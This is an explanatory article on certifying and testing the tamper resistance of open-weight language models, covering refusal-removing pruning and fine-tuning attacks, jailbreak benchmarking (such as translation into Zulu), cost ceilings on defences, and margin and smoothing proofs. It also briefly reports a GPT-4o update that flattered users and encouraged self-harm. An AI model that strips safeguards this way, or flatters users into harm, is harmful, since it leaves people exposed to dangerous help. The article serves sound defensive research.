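# Certified guarantees and empirical robustness for language models whose weights can be edited

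## What would it mean to guarantee safety when the weights can be edited?

A language model is a program that continues text. It turns a prompt into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer's computation depends on stored numbers called weights, or parameters, which the developer sets by training. Large models have billions of them. Most developers also train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. This refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so anyone who has the weights can change it.

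An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its safeguards. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such attacks, counts dozens of defences proposed in the past several years. The usual evidence for a defence is empirical robustness, meaning that it withstood a finite list of attacks tried by its designers. A guarantee would have to cover attacks that nobody has tried. That requires a proof, which needs an exact statement of what the attacker may change and what must stay true afterwards.

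### How refusals get into the weights, and out again

Most of a model's layers contain a feed-forward network. It multiplies the incoming numbers by one set of weights to get several thousand intermediate values, transforms them, and multiplies the result by another set of weights to produce its output. Each intermediate value is called a channel, or neuron. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has about 131,000 neurons. Pruning a neuron means setting its value to zero. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this by zeroing the weights that produce the value and the weights that carry it onward, so the neuron contributes nothing to any answer.

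In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests together with refusals, or ranks its answers, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data, using the same kind of small adjustments, and each round of adjustment is called an update. A user can therefore fine-tune a model to answer harmful requests as easily as the developer trained it to refuse them. According to Hossain and colleagues, a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken them. Pruning is cruder, but it can also suppress refusals because they may depend on few neurons. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) set out to repair this weakness.

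### Who is in a position to edit

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users only send prompts. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run the training themselves and can inspect the data. Developers of hosted models can also undo mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI returned to an earlier version in 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. For a hosted model, a guarantee against weight edits matters mainly if somebody steals the weights.

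A different problem arises when an operator runs a model on hardware it does not fully control, such as rented machines. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for checking a model's computation cryptographically, lists compromised servers, malicious fine-tuning and injected code as realistic ways for an outsider to alter the weights or activations. Because the operator wants the original model to run, it would be enough to detect the change and stop the model. Casper and colleagues also discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure machines, though they expect it to help only in niche applications.

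Once the weights are public, nobody is left to do the detecting. Users have white-box access, meaning they can read and change the weights and internal activations. They can fine-tune or prune the model, merge it with another one, store its weights at lower precision, or switch off any filter the developer supplied with it. The developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves and withstand users' attempts to remove it.

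### A certificate and a test

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every weight change in a stated set, called the edit set, or that breaking the property takes at least a stated amount of effort. Let E be the edit set, X a set of prompts, and P the property that the answers must have. The first kind of certificate states that for every edit e in E and every prompt x in X, the edited model's answer to x satisfies P. E, X and P must all be specified. "This model is robust to pruning" leaves open how many neurons are removed, which prompts are covered and what counts as a bad answer, so nobody could prove or refute it.

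A tester tries a few edits from E on a few prompts from X and records what happens. Testing ten edits on 300 prompts takes 3,000 checks, but there are about 8.6 billion ways to remove just two neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, and the number of ways to remove 655 of them (half a percent) has nearly 1,800 digits. Testing random edits does not solve this problem, because attackers do not choose edits at random. When Ying and colleagues removed a random 5% of the neurons from a defended version of this model, a classifier judged 2 of 313 answers harmful. When they instead removed the 5% most closely linked to refusal, it judged 18 harmful.

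The relevant opponent is an adaptive attacker, who studies the defended model and chooses the attack accordingly. The attacker in the main *Mask2Shield* tests is only partly adaptive. It ranks the neurons afresh on the defended model, which is much harder to withstand than reusing an old list, but it keeps the attack's original settings and never retrains the model. A certificate holds however clever the attacker is, as long as the attack stays inside E.

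For a certificate that bounds the effort of a fine-tuning attack, the natural unit is recovery time, the number of training updates the attack needs to restore a removed behaviour or capability. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count updates until the model's average error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold. Their certificates use a quantity that the defender can compute from the released model to give a lower bound on recovery time. The bound must hold for the fastest attack in a stated family. They call a certificate attack-relative if the family contains a single attack, with its training method and step sizes fixed, and robust if the family is larger. The difference is large in practice because an attacker can freely change the training method. Recovery time includes only the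 updates, so any work the attacker does on the weights beforehand has to be counted separately.

Four edit sets cover most of the claims that researchers make. From smallest to largest, roughly, they are:

- Removal of at most K neurons. This set is finite, so in principle somebody could check every member, though the numbers above show how soon that becomes hopeless.
- Changes below a size limit. The usual measure treats all the weights as one long list and takes the distance between the old list and the new one. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for classifiers. To change the predicted class of a given input, an edit must have a size of at least γ/(√2·L), where γ is the lead of the correct class's score over the next best and L limits how fast the scores can move as the weights move.
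- Fine-tuning within a budget of updates, examples or money. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, under which no amount of training makes the model harmful, from weak resistance, under which training takes at least a given number of steps and the defender tries to push that number beyond what the attacker can afford.
- Any change at all. This includes overwriting every weight with those of an unsafe model, so a promise of refusal cannot survive it.

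The sets of edits do not nest neatly. Zeroing one large group of weights may move the model further than thousands of small fine-tuning updates would. A certificate for one set does not cover edits outside it.

### Harmful and still useful

An attack succeeds only if the edited model answers harmful requests and keeps most of its ability. Anyone can replace a model's weights with random numbers, and the result will no longer refuse anything, but it will not help anyone either. Hossain and colleagues therefore accept an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% of its original value. Without that limit, they found, some models scored as very harmful even though they were so damaged that their practical help to a criminal was in doubt. The 10% limit is a convention, and measured harmfulness rose further when they relaxed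 it to 20%, so the same model can look more or less resistant depending on the limit the evaluator chooses.

The pruning experiments show why the condition is necessary. Ying and colleagues removed neurons from their defended Llama model and used a second model to check whether its answers were valid text. All 313 answers were valid with 2% of neurons removed, 213 were valid with 5% removed, and none were valid with 10% removed. The harmfulness classifier still marked 16 of the 313 answers at 10% as successful attacks, even though the model was producing repetitive nonsense.

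Defenders face the same requirement. A model that refuses everything satisfies "never gives a harmful answer" under many edits, but it is useless. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires stability, meaning that the defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original did.

Harmfulness is much harder to define as a property P than usefulness, which has accepted tests. The same paper leaves the definition to the defender and acknowledges that there is no consensus on it. In experiments, researchers use an automatic judge to decide what counts as harmful, and the choice of judge can determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three unmodified models with an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. The attack success rate, the share of harmful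 test prompts that the model answers after an attack, was 96.0% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for how specific and convincing they were. Of the 50 final replies they read from one of the models, 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

A mathematical proof of safety must replace the ordinary meaning of "harmful" with a computable condition, such as "the highest-scoring class stays the same" or "this classifier's score stays below 0.5". The certificate is only as good as that condition. If a classifier fails to flag a dangerous answer, a proof about the classifier's score does not rule that answer out.

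### Attacks bound the truth from above, proofs from below

The breaking budget is the smallest amount of editing, in neurons, training steps or money, that defeats a safeguard and leaves the model useful. Every model has a breaking budget in each of these units, but nobody can measure it directly because it is a minimum over all possible attacks.

The method for bounding the breaking budget comes from earlier work on image classifiers, where the attacker alters the picture rather than the weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define the minimum distortion as the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's decision. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the minimum can't be larger than a change that worked. A lower bound is a size below which no change works, and it has to be proved, because neither finding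 attacks nor failing to find them can establish it. The same argument applies to weights. Suppose an attacker removes 2,000 neurons and gets a useful model that answers harmful requests, while a mathematician proves that removing 5 or fewer can't do this. The breaking budget is then somewhere from 6 to 2,000 neurons. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof would raise the lower bound.

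A failed attack changes neither bound on the breaking budget. It shows only that one edit does not work, so the breaking budget could still be 6. This is the main reason to distrust a defence supported only by a list of failed attacks, however long. Successful attacks are more informative because they can set an upper limit on the budget. Ying and colleagues cite an attack called NeuroStrike, which removed fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in the layers it targeted and reached an average success rate of 76.9% across more than 20 open-weight models. If a model broken this way stays useful, its breaking budget is at most that fraction, and no later test can raise that limit.

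Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the lower bound with a score, CLEVER, computed from a sample of the classifier's gradients (its rates of change near the input). For a large network, this takes much less computation than a proof. But a sample can miss the steepest point, which makes the estimate higher than the actual lower bound. The estimate may even exceed the true minimum, so it is not a guarantee.

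### No harmful answers to 313 prompts

Several of the pruning studies use the 313 forbidden prompts of StrongREJECT, a benchmark introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), and some report harmful answers to 0 out of 313. Suppose the edited model gives harmful answers to a share p of all prompts from some source, and the tester draws 313 of them independently. The chance of seeing no harmful answer is (1 − p)^313, which is about 1 in 560 if p is 2% and about 1 in 5 if p is 0.5%. The chance drops to 5% when p is 0.95%, so 0.95% is the 95% upper bound on p. Medical researchers use a shortcut for trials in which no patient suffered a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that with more than 30 patients, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of patients. Here 3/313 gives 0.96%.

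The calculation assumes independent draws from one source, but the StrongREJECT prompts were not drawn that way. The benchmark's designers wrote some by hand, generated others with language models, took the rest from older collections, and kept only prompts that leading models refused. The 1% applies at best to further prompts that the same process would produce, not to the prompts that people who misuse a model will write themselves.

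The bound also applies to only one edit. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 0 harmful answers out of 313 before editing and 221 after pruning. The paper's defended 3-billion-parameter model gave 0 out of 313 under one method of choosing which neurons to remove, and 7 out of 313 (2.2%) when two methods were combined. The bound calculated from the first result was valid for that edit, but the second edit produced a rate more than twice as high as the bound.

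Even for that one edit and that source of prompts, a user could still get a harmful answer by trying repeatedly if the rate is just under 1%. Nguyen and colleagues note that 90 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, succeed at least once about 60% of the time. They also asked an unmodified Llama 2 model the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, at a common randomness setting. Their grading model had found no harmful answers from this model in the main benchmark with no attack applied, but it now found at least one for half of the requests, although some of the output was incoherent or off the subject.

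## Can any guarantee survive unlimited edits?

Against the largest edit set, any change at all, a promise of refusal fails because the attacker can swap in the weights of an unsafe model. The replacement argument extends this to every property of the released weights:

1. Somebody who can edit without limit can reach every setting of the weights.
2. At least one setting of the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and neurons that the weights fill in) is a model that is both capable and harmful.
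3. Therefore, no property of the released weights alone can rule that model out.

An attacker who can edit weights without limit can reach the same set of models from any release of a given architecture. The claim that no reachable model is both capable and harmful is therefore true either for every release of that architecture or for none. If it is true, it holds even for a release with no safety training.

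### Does a capable and harmful setting exist?

The premise that an attacker can reach every setting is hard to dispute, since whoever holds the weights can overwrite all of them. Even a restricted editing method can produce a very different model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power, leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a correction to each. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width limits its rank. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, such corrections can turn any transformer, the type of network behind most language models, into any other transformer of the same size. The required rank is half the embedding size, the number of values that represent each token. At that rank, the two thin matrices that correct a square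 weight matrix together contain as many numbers as the weight matrix itself, so this is not a small edit. The theorem also does not show whether training would find the right corrections.

People have often produced capable versions of current language models that do not refuse. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its performance on GPQA, a test of advanced science.

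The premise is less certain if "harmful" means able to give seriously dangerous help, because a model that never refuses may still lack the necessary knowledge. When Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on biology tasks, it did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. But their failure to find a better setting does not prove that none exists.

A very small network can lack the capacity for some tasks. One with 1,000 weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 2,000 bytes, about as much as a page of text, so no edit can make it reproduce a long technical manual from a short prompt. This guarantee holds against every change of weights, but it comes from the network's size rather than from any safety training. It also disappears if the attacker enlarges the network. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes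 an attacker who inserts extra layers to undo a broad class of defences that slow retraining. At the extreme, an attacker could attach a complete second model and set the original's contribution to zero.

### From possibility to cost

A harmful setting of the weights can exist without anybody knowing how to find it. Rosati and colleagues give an example with only two weights, a and b. The model takes an input x, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs a·b·x. The attacker wants it to output x. Suppose the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1. It always outputs 0, but one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can take it to a = 1 and b = 1, where it outputs x. If the developer instead releases it with both weights at 0, it still always outputs 0, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

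The weight values that the attacker wants exist both for the model with two weights and for a model with billions. With two weights, the attacker can type in the right values. Nobody can work out the right values for billions of weights by looking at them, so a real attacker has to search for them or copy them. The replacement argument shows that the search can succeed, but not how much work it would take.

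*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) defines the difficulty of adapting a model to a task much like a breaking budget, as the fewest resources any strategy needs to reach a chosen level of performance. The attacker must be able to carry out each strategy in practice. If a strategy works only with a particular learning rate (the size of the training steps), the total includes the trial runs needed to find that rate.

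The effort needed to find weights for a capable model that doesn't refuse has an upper limit, which is the effort of training one from scratch. Anyone with the developer's data, skill and computing power could start from random weights, repeat the original training, and leave out the refusal training.

### The cheapest route sets the ceiling

Suppose a developer certifies that an attacker must spend at least B to obtain a capable and harmful model. The attacker has at least four routes:

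- tamper with the release, at cost T;
- train a model from scratch, at cost S;
- distil another model, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs, at cost D;
- adopt a different model that is already available, at cost A.

Each price includes the removal of any safeguards that the resulting model has, and every route must reach the same level of usefulness and harm. If any route costs less than B, the certificate is false. Therefore

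B ≤ min(T, S, D, A).

If the edit set is unlimited, the developer cannot avoid this limit by certifying only how much effort tampering takes. An attacker can train or download another model and copy its weights over the released ones, enlarging the network if necessary. This counts as tampering, and it takes little more effort than obtaining the other model.

A defence built into the release can raise T, but it does not make other developers' models harder to obtain. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) set the goal of making harmful fine-tuning require so many resources that an adversary would rather start from scratch. Once a defence achieves this, increasing the resources needed for tampering adds no further protection. They also noted that malicious users can get around access restrictions by turning to any equally capable model that is openly available.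 Malicious users can get around defences in the weights in the same way.

The following example shows how much this matters. All the prices are invented.

| Route | No defence | Defence added | Defence added, no comparable open model | Defence added, but somebody shares a tampered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the release | $200 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Train from scratch | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
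| Distil another model | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| Adopt an available model | $2,000 | $2,000 | impossible | $0 |
| **Cheapest route** | **$200** | **$2,000** | **$500,000** | **$0** |

The defence makes tampering 2,500 times as expensive, which raises the cost of obtaining a harmful model to $500,000 if no comparable open model exists. A better defence could raise that to as much as $8 million. If a comparable open model does exist, attackers switch to it and the cost rises only tenfold.

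The last column shows what happens if one attacker pays the $500,000 and publishes the result. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that cooperating attackers could share a recovered model this way and pay for the recovery only once. People already share models without safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. For an attacker satisfied with one of those models, A is close to zero.

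The ceiling also limits how much a defence can multiply the attacker's cost. Sakamoto and colleagues call this multiplier the locking factor, κ. Adapting the defended model must cost at least κ times as much as adapting the original. In the example, adapting the original costs $200. If the attacker can adopt another model for $2,000, κ cannot exceed 10. If the cheapest alternative is distillation at $8 million, κ can be as high as 40,000.

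These limits can change after release, even though the released weights do not. S falls when hardware or training methods improve, and A falls when another developer publishes a comparable model. A cost guarantee that includes these routes therefore needs to state the date it applies to.

### Four claims that could be true

Developers can weaken the claim in four ways, and they can combine them.

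Researchers can assume a bound on the edit, so that the attacker can no longer reach every setting of the weights, and they have proofs for some bounded sets of edits. But an attacker does not have to respect the bound. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a worst-case analysis has to cover fine-tuning, pruning, model merging, distillation and several other kinds of change. A limit on pruning does not restrict the others. Bounded guarantees are more useful against accidents, since a company that prunes a model to fit on a phone is not trying to break the model's safeguards. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues separate a "safety regime", where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security regime" with motivated attackers.

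Researchers can instead allow every edit and guarantee that an attack takes a minimum amount of effort, set below the ceiling. They often state this minimum in training updates, which can make a defence sound stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained an image generator to resist editing pictures that their owners had protected. An attack removed this behaviour from an ordinary version after one pass through the attacker's images, but had not removed it from a hardened version after 20. They nevertheless described the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security" (a GPU is the type of chip that runs such training).

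Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer commits to a defence before release, while the attacker can decide afterwards to train for longer. They cite an observation from earlier research on adversarial attacks that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Testing a defence against a fixed amount of training therefore gives little information about the minimum needed to break it.

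A guarantee can count an attack as successful only if the edited model is still useful. This condition can't by itself save a guarantee against unlimited edits, because an attacker could replace all the weights with those of a model that is both capable and harmful. If the edits or the attacker's resources are limited, however, the condition lets a defence succeed by making the edited model useless, even if it doesn't prevent harmful answers. Zloczower and colleagues describe "self-destruction" defences, which let the attacker train the model towards harmful answers but are meant to make its general ability collapse as a result.

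The ceiling also depends on how useful the model must remain after the attack. An attacker who would be satisfied with the ability of a two-year-old model can download one, but an attacker who needs the full ability of the best open model may have no other model to adopt.

Finally, a developer can claim only that the release adds little to what attackers already have. This can be true even if the weights resist no attacks. It depends on how much the release lowers the price of an attacker's cheapest route. In the invented example, an undefended release lowers that price from $2,000 to $200 if a comparable open model exists, and from $8 million to $200 if none does. The developer might reasonably call the first change small, but not the second. Wallace and colleagues used this kind of reasoning for gpt-oss, comparing their maliciously trained versions with other open models. Such a claim depends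 on measurements of the models available at the time, and it covers only one release. Each release in a series may add little to the one before, while the series as a whole adds a lot.

### Attackers outside the threat model

Researchers usually deal with part of the ceiling by assumption. Many published threat models, which describe what an attacker wants and can do, leave out attackers who can build their own model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which proposes a defence against fine-tuning, assumes that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the computing power used to pretrain the model. Pretraining is the long initial training on general text, and an attacker with enough computing power to do it could make a model without safeguards. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers with the budget to train a model from scratch or distil one. Sakamoto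 and colleagues likewise assume a budget far below the cost of either. Wallace and colleagues allow their attacker a computing budget of millions of dollars, but not the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

It is reasonable to exclude attackers who can make an equivalent model, because no defence in the weights can stop them and they have less need of the release. But defences are often tested against a much smaller budget than making such a model would require. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. An attacker with a million dollars can pay for far more than that and still be unable to pretrain a leading model. The exclusion does not cover this attacker, and surviving 500 steps is no evidence that a defence would stop them.

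Excluding attackers who can afford pretraining or distillation also assumes that they will not help those who can't. If a wealthy group trains a harmful model and publishes it, someone with almost no budget can download it. An attacker who can't afford pretraining or distillation can also use a model that another developer has released. A threat model that ignores these options can support a claim about the cost of tampering with one release, but not about the cost of obtaining a harmful model.

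Kang and colleagues do not consider attackers who train a replacement model from scratch. They also assume that the attacker lacks the original, unprotected weights of the parts the developer modified, because copying those back would remove the protection without any training. This assumption can hold if the developer releases the model only in its protected form, but the experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose unprotected weights were already public.

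## What can be proved about small weight changes?

The replacement argument applies when an attacker can move the weights to any values. If every edit must stay below some size, researchers can prove that particular model decisions will not change. The two main methods are margin bounds, which put an upper limit on how far a weight change can move the model's scores, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote among many copies of the model, each with random noise in its weights.

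### A margin bound for one layer

The last layer of a language model scores every possible next token. Each token has its own row of weights, and its score is the sum of the numbers z₁, z₂, … from the layers below, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. The margin m is the top-scoring token's score minus another token's score. As long as m stays positive for every other token, the model's most probable next token stays the same.

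Suppose an attacker may change each weight in this layer by at most e. Changing the weight on z₁ moves a score by at most e·|z₁|, so changing the whole row moves it by at most e·S, where S is the sum of the absolute inputs |z₁| + |z₂| + … . The worst edit lowers the top token's score by e·S and raises the rival's by the same amount. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2eS, and the top token keeps its lead if

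e < m / (2S).

With a margin of 2 and a sum of 400, the decision is safe for every e below 0.0025. This limit cannot be raised, because at 0.0025 the worst edit brings the margin to zero. Evans and Tanner's bound has the same form, a margin divided by a measure of sensitivity.

### What happens with more layers

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, proved the one-layer result as a lemma and extended it to edits in earlier layers of a simple feed-forward network. Each output of the edited layer moves by at most e·S, as before. The function between layers cannot enlarge a difference. In the next layer, each output is a weighted sum of inputs that have all moved by at most e·S, so it moves by at most e·S times the sum of the absolute weights in its row. Let r be the largest such row sum in a layer.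 Every layer on the way multiplies the possible error by its own r. At the end, the margin depends on the difference between two rows of the last layer. If D is the sum of the absolute differences between those rows, the margin moves by at most

e · S · r₁ · r₂ · … · D.

Suppose the margin is again 2 and the sum 400, D is 20, and every r is 10 (these numbers are invented). An edit to the second-to-last layer is safe if e is below 0.00025. With ten more layers in between, the limit falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the attacker can change all layers at once, the errors from each layer add up, and the earlier changes also enlarge the inputs to later layers.

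The bound is correct but usually far too cautious. Multiplying the factors treats the most damaging change for one layer as the most damaging for every later layer too, which is rarely true. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call such products overly pessimistic in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known sensitivity. An exact answer is infeasible to compute for large networks. Even the corresponding question about input changes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

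Tsai and colleagues tested their theory on a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits. They added the bound to the training objective, so that training also reduced the network's sensitivity to weight changes. When they stored the weights at 2 bits each, this network lost about a third as much accuracy as an ordinary one. They also concluded that the bound can cover only small weight changes, because the error grows so fast through the layers.

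### Margin bounds for transformers

Guarantees are harder to prove for transformers because their attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, have no fixed limit on how much they can amplify a change in their input. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention layers and restricted the weights throughout training so they could calculate a limit for the whole model. Their limit applies to input changes, but it matters for weight changes too, because an edit to an early layer affects the output by changing the input to later layers.

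They trained a model with 145 million weights that could amplify an input change at most tenfold. It predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they loosened the restriction enough to reach 39.4%, the calculated limit on amplification rose to 10²⁶⁴. A certificate for the early layers would have to divide the margin by a similarly large factor, and the usual 16-bit number formats cannot store a change that small. The less restricted model's measured behaviour was much less extreme than the limit suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model.

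In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues use ranges instead of a product of factors. They give every weight a lower and an upper limit, calculate the resulting range of each layer's outputs in turn, and then search for the widest limits that still guarantee a chosen accuracy. The calculated ranges grow with the depth and width of the network, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. In their language-model experiments, they certified only small classifiers that detected hate speech or labelled texts as negative, neutral or positive. The classifiers took their input from language models whose weights stayed fixed, so the certificates did not cover edits to the language models.

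In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) avoid the problem of depth by allowing edits only to selected weights in the last layer. For each selected weight, they multiply the largest permitted change by the largest input that the weight receives on a stated set of texts. They then add up these products across the top token's row and a rival's row. If the total is below the margin for every rival, no combination of permitted edits can change the prediction. This is the one-layer bound with a separate limit for each weight, so a weight that receives only tiny inputs may change a lot.

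Eamaz and Soltanalian found 27,550 weights in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, whose signs can be flipped in any combination. They tested the certificate on 8,192 fresh pieces of text, checking eight steps of continuation for each, and it failed on at most 6. From this they calculated a failure rate of at most 0.26% on such texts. In SmolLM2-1.7B, they found 21,874 such weights. These are certificates for real language models, but the OLMoE set contains only about 0.0004% of the model's weights, and they chose weights that matter little to the predictions, so an attacker would edit others.

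### Voting among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works without any calculation through the layers. The certifier adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to every weight and asks the resulting copy for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether its reply to a certain prompt is a refusal. The certifier repeats this with many copies and takes the majority decision. If a share p of the noisy copies refuse, the majority will still refuse after any weight change shorter than

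R = s · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts the share of a bell curve to the left of a point into that point's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The length of a change is the distance between the old and new lists of weights, whereas the margin example limited the change to each weight separately.

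The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the released weights, which an edit shifts as a whole. In the worst case, all the copies that fail to refuse lie beyond a flat boundary, and the edit moves the cloud straight towards it. Along that direction, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s. Before the edit, a share p of the copies lies on the safe side, so the boundary is s·Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. An edit of that length puts the centre on the boundary, and half of the copies then fail. If the failing copies were arranged any other way, making half of the copies fail would take an edit at least as long.

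For a model with 7 billion weights, s = 0.001 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.001 × 2.33, or about 0.0023. The typical length of the noise is s times the square root of the number of weights, which is 0.001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 84. The model withstands almost all random changes of length 84, but the certificate covers deliberately chosen changes only up to length 0.0023, which is about 36,000 times shorter.

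Both figures are right because random noise spreads over 7 billion directions, and typically only about 0.001 of it points along any one of them, while an attacker can put the whole edit into the most damaging direction. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases on several open-weight models. Moving the weights a considerable distance in random directions barely changed scores for safety, mathematics and general knowledge. Even a short move in the worst direction found destroyed all the abilities measured.

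Testing more copies hardly raises the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all refused, the 99% confidence lower bound on p would be about 0.99995, which gives a radius of 3.9 times s. Adding more noise raises the radius in proportion but also damages the model.

### Why this does not certify a released chat model

Chen and colleagues measured how far different kinds of training move the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from Alibaba. They put the size of the guaranteed region at 0.01, using noise of 0.003 per weight.

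| Change to the model | Length |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed region | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Difference between the base model and the chat model | 26 |
| Difference between the chat model and its official 1M version | 152 |

Even 0.01 overstates the radius within which the formula guarantees a safe majority when 90% of the noisy copies are safe, as in their example. That radius is only about 0.004, and at 0.01 the formula guarantees only that at least 2% of the copies remain safe. The fine-tuning on harmful requests is the shortest edit in the table, so length is a poor measure of danger, but even this edit is seven times as long as the radius of the guaranteed region. Pruning is also far outside the region. If removing one neuron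 zeroes 8,000 weights with a typical size of 0.02, the change has a length of about 1.8, so proofs about removed neurons need a different kind of edit set.

Covering an edit of 0.071 with p = 0.99 would require more noise, about 0.03 per weight, but random noise of 0.006 already brought Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. Training can make a model more tolerant of noise. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 127 million weights while adding noise to them. Noise of 0.035 per weight then raised its average prediction error from 3.11 to 3.52, compared with a rise from 3.05 to 7.41 for a normally trained model. If a developer could make a model with 7 billion weights equally tolerant and keep p at 0.99, the radius would be about 0.08. That would cover the shortest run in the table, but an attacker could train for longer or with larger steps.

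A margin certificate also guarantees much less than safe conversation. It covers the choice of the next token after one particular text. A 300-token reply involves 300 such choices, so the smallest margin among them limits the guarantee for the whole reply. That margin will often be close to zero, because many sentences can continue in two equally good ways. Once an edit changes one token, the rest of the reply continues from a text that the certificate did not cover. Chat programs also usually choose tokens partly at random, so a less probable token can appear even if the most probable one has not changed.

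Smoothing can handle whole replies because an automatic judge can read the complete text and make the yes-or-no decision. But the prompts and the judge are fixed in advance, and an attacker can use other prompts. Brau and colleagues add that this kind of certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently gives a harmful answer, smoothing certifies that it will keep giving that answer.

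Smoothing has another weakness that margin bounds do not share. Its certificate covers the vote among noisy copies of the model, but someone who downloads the weights can edit them and run the edited model once, without noise. That single model may answer a harmful request even if most of its noisy copies would refuse. A company that hosts the model could always use the vote, with many times the computation of a single run, but its users cannot edit the weights anyway.

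### Faults, rounding and cooperative updates

The proofs are more useful when the operator wants the model to keep working as before, for example despite a hardware fault or an attacker who can flip a few bits in memory but cannot rewrite the whole model. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) presents BFAVerifier, a program that either proves that no such attack can succeed on a given low-precision network or identifies all the vulnerable weights. The set of edits considered is realistic because the attacker's access to memory is limited. An operator who can detect the change directly does not need such a proof.

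Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. If the permitted values are evenly spaced, rounding to the nearest one changes each weight by at most half the spacing. In the one-layer example, any spacing below 0.005 therefore keeps the decision the same. Eamaz and Soltanalian also studied storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens at lower precision. In GPT-2, they certified 50,623 weights whose signs could flip without changing any prediction on 23,735 texts. Of these, 38,783 remained safe under all five memory formats they tested.

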